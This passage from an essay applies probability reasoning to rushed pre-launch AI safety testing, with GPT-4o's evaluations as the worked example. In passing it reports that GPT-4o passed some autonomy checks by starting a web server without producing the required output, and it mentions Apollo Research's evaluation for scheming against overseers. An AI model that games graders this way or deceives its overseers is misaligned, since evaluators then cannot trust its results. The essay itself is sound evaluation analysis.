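A short testing window matters only because it limits what testers can do. If a reader knows how many trials the testers ran, which tools they gave the model and how hard they worked on elicitation, the length of the window adds almost no information. Three thousand independent conversations are equally good evidence whether they took two days or 20. A reader who has estimated the detection probability from these details shouldn't then lower it because the window was short.

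Counting calendar days can even be misleading. Another of Kahn and colleagues' sources said that the teams testing GPT-4o worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. Nine such days contain at least 180 hours, about as many as 22 ordinary working days, although exhausted people get less done per hour and make more mistakes. Long windows also have a drawback, as Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the version the evaluators received no longer resembles the one the company releases.

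Most readers don't have such details and can reasonably use the number of days instead. They should use it once, to set the detection probability, and not adjust for the deadline again. To check their work, they can compare the final figure with the prior. If a pass seems to have made the hazard more likely, and they had no reason to change the prior, they have probably subtracted for the deadline twice.

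Reassuring facts can also be counted twice. A new model's similarity to a well-tested predecessor supports a low prior probability of hazards, but it is a reason to think this week's tests were good at finding hazards only if the testers reused software or methods they had already refined on the older model.

If the developer and an outside evaluator each ran an independent five-day test with a 33% detection probability and found nothing, a reader can multiply the odds of a hazard by the ratio of 0.71 twice. This lowers the chance of a hazard from 10% to 5.2%. If the evaluator only reran the developer's prompts, the chance stays close to 7.3%, the result after one test. Real pairs of tests usually fall in between, because evaluators read the same research and often use the same public benchmarks.

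### When the haste itself is in doubt

So far we have assumed that the reader knows how long the tests took, but often the only evidence is an anonymous report, which may be wrong. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for evidence that is too vague or ambiguous to treat as certain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the rule is to calculate the answer under each assumption and average the answers, weighting each by the probability that its assumption is true.

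Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that testing took five days and a 30% chance that it took 20. The chance of a hazard after a pass is then 0.7 × 7.3% + 0.3 × 2.3%, or 5.8%. Accepting the report of five days outright would give 7.3%, and ignoring it would give 2.3%.

It is more accurate to average at the end of the calculation than to average the days first. Averaging the days gives 9.5 days of testing and, with the detection formula used earlier, a 5.2% chance of a hazard. This is a little too low, because the first few days of testing add more to the detection probability than the last few.

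Repeating an account shouldn't change the weights. The lawsuits that copied the Washington Post's account of GPT-4o, such as the Lines complaint from the Tech Justice Law Project, would probably contain the same passage whether or not it was accurate, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The sources who spoke to Kahn and colleagues are stronger evidence, because new witnesses are less likely to come forward if a story is false, though some may have been the same people who spoke to other newspapers.

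### Alarms raised in a short test

An alarm from a short test is much stronger evidence of a hazard than a pass is of safety. The likelihood ratio for an alarm is d / f, which doctors call the positive likelihood ratio. In the 20-day test, 80 of the 125 alarms are true, so an alarm raises the chance of a hazard from 10% to 64%. In the five-day test, 33 of the 78 alarms are true, so an alarm raises the chance to 42%. That is a rise of 32 percentage points, whereas a pass in the same test lowers the chance by less than three.

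The 42% figure assumes that the short test raises as many false alarms as the long one. It may raise fewer, because testers who run a quarter of the trials have fewer chances to be wrong. If false alarms fell in the same proportion as true ones, to about 2%, an alarm would be as reliable after five days as after 20 and would need no discount.

On the other hand, haste can cause false alarms, for example when testers misread a record. If haste doubled the false-alarm rate to 10%, an alarm in the five-day test would raise the chance of a hazard to 27%. That is still well above the prior and high enough to justify a retest before launch.

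Checking an alarm can be quick. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o could act autonomously, a few attempts passed the automated grader. Staff read the records and found that the model had not really done the tasks. In one case, according to OpenAI, it had started a web server but ignored the requirement to produce output from an AI model. The records gave staff a much better reason to dismiss the alarm than a guess about what might have gone wrong.

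The 8.0% figure above applies when a reader sees only a pass and suspects that lenient reviewers dismissed alarms in private. A visible alarm needs a different calculation. If the system card shows that a five-day test raised an alarm, and the developer explained the alarm without retesting, the estimate starts at 42%. If the explanation is correct, the test was faulty and the estimate returns to 10%. A reader who thinks the explanation is 80% likely to be correct would take the weighted average of the two, about 16%, which is higher than a pass could have produced.

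### When a rushed pass is worthless

Some critics treat a rushed pass as no evidence at all. They are right when a model with the hazard is as likely to pass as a model without it. This happens when the tests are too short to detect the hazard, as with a harm that takes months to develop, or when the company dismisses every alarm, so that every model passes.

A medical test done too early can be useless, even if it is done correctly. *A Statistical Model to Assess Risk for Supporting COVID-19 Quarantine Decisions* reports that a laboratory test for COVID-19 almost always comes back negative on the first and second days after infection, but misses only about 20% of infections by the eighth day. Someone with a 10% chance of having caught the virus still has a 10% chance after a negative result on day one, but only about a 2% chance after a negative result on day eight.

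A short AI test is rarely that bad for every hazard. Charnock and colleagues want longer testing windows but accept that short ones can give some confidence that a model's abilities are within acceptable limits. A short test also sets an upper limit on how often a rare failure happens. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) puts that limit at 0.57% for a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts.

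A pass can also be evidence but too weak to change a decision. If a hospital will use a model only when the estimated chance of some hazard is below 5%, a five-day pass that lowers the estimate from 10% to 7.3% won't change its decision. The critics are right about the pass for the hospital's purposes, although a second independent test might lower the estimate enough.

### When a pass is just a pass

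The opposite view is that a pass means the same thing however long the testing took, since the model either failed the tests or it didn't. This holds if the extra days would not have changed the detection probability, for instance because the testers could run plenty of conversations in the first five days, or because they would have spent the rest of a longer window waiting for meetings.

The discount is too small to matter when the prior probability of a hazard is very low and the harm would be mild. The narrowest claim, that the tests found no hazard, needs no discount at all, because it is true whatever the deadline was.

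In other cases, it confuses the result with what the result is evidence for. A pass after five days of testing and a pass after 20 may look identical in a system card, but in the illustrative example, hazardous models pass the five-day evaluation more than three times as often as the 20-day one.

Both views can be right about a single test. StrongREJECT is a public set of 313 harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of passing it without a failure. With a 10% prior and no false alarms, a pass lowers the chance of that hazard only to 7.5%. But a model that misbehaves once in 100 prompts would pass only about 4% of the time, so a pass lowers the chance of that hazard from 10% to 0.5%. The largest of the paper's eight test sets has 2,100 prompts, which is still too few to bring the chance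 of missing a one-in-1,000 failure below 5%. Running one of these sets over a month instead of overnight doesn't change the chance of catching that failure, because the number of prompts is the same.

### The GPT-4o finding

OpenAI found that GPT-4o did not exceed "medium" risk in any of four categories: hacking, biological and similar threats, autonomy, and persuasion. The hazard is therefore that GPT-4o deserved a "high" rating in at least one of them. It makes sense to estimate this hazard separately for persuasion, because its tests and evidence were so different from the others.

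The prior for a "high" rating in at least one of the other three should be low, because GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, on English text and code, and staff expected it to pass. A range of 1% to 5%, with a central estimate of 2%, seems reasonable. Researchers knew less about how persuasive such models were, so 5% to 20%, with a central estimate of 10%, is more suitable for persuasion.

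The tests seem to have had a fair chance of finding a serious ability, even though the last round took only about a week. OpenAI ran these evaluations throughout training, with a final sweep before launch. For the biology tests, it trained a research version of GPT-4o to answer dangerous questions. It also based some evaluations on weaknesses that outside experts had found in earlier checkpoints.

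The hacking scores were also far from alarming. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each of 172 puzzles, and it solved 19% of the high-school puzzles, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. GPT-4.5 later did considerably better on similar puzzles, and OpenAI still rated it below medium risk. Better elicitation would have had to improve GPT-4o's performance enormously to reveal a "high" ability.

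Other facts suggest a lower detection probability. The teams had not finished or verified all their work by the launch, and the reviewers had little time. During the hacking tests, GPT-4o sometimes printed files so large that they filled its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. Better software might have prevented that. A range of 40% to 80% allows for these problems. For persuasion, which is harder to measure before release, 20% to 60% is more realistic.

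Each range in the table runs between the results from the most and least favourable inputs. All the inputs are judgements, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| | Hacking, biology or autonomy | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance of a "high" rating | 2% (1–5%) | 10% (5–20%) |
| Detection probability | 60% (40–80%) | 40% (20–60%) |
| Share of alarms explained away | 10% (0–25%) | 10% (0–25%) |
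| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of a "high" rating after the pass | 1.0% (0.2–3.7%) | 7% (2–18%) |
| Same central prior, with the best test in the range | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Discount | About half a point | About 2.5 points |

For hacking, biology and autonomy, the reader should still be about 99% confident in OpenAI's finding. Most of that confidence comes from the low prior, since the tests only halved an already small chance that the finding was wrong. Staff could reasonably complain about the process and still expect it to give the right answer. METR's later result on autonomy agrees with this finding. Apollo Research also thought GPT-4o was probably not capable of catastrophic scheming, which means tricking its overseers to pursue a goal. But Apollo used only basic agents and modest elicitation, so its result deserves less weight than its conclusion alone would suggest.

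The 7% persuasion estimate doesn't yet account for the higher ratings from tests after the launch. If those tests had a 60% chance of detecting the hazard and a 5% false-alarm rate, the higher ratings would raise the estimate to 47%. If OpenAI is right that the tests were flawed, the ratings aren't evidence and the estimate stays at 7%.

A reader who gives OpenAI's explanation an 80% chance of being right should end up at about 15%, and one who gives it a 50% chance should end up at 27%. OpenAI knew far more about the tests than any outsider, and the wide gap between the two results makes an error plausible. But it also had a strong interest in that explanation and hasn't published the evidence for it.

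OpenAI could therefore help most by disclosing what the flaw in the GPT-4o test was and how the model scored once testers corrected it. A "medium" result from a sound repeat of the test would lower the persuasion estimate to about 3%, while proof that the original alarm was sound would raise it to 47%. Full details of how the testers spent the week before launch would matter much less. With a 10% prior, and leaving the later alarm aside, those details could only put the estimate between about 4% and 9%.
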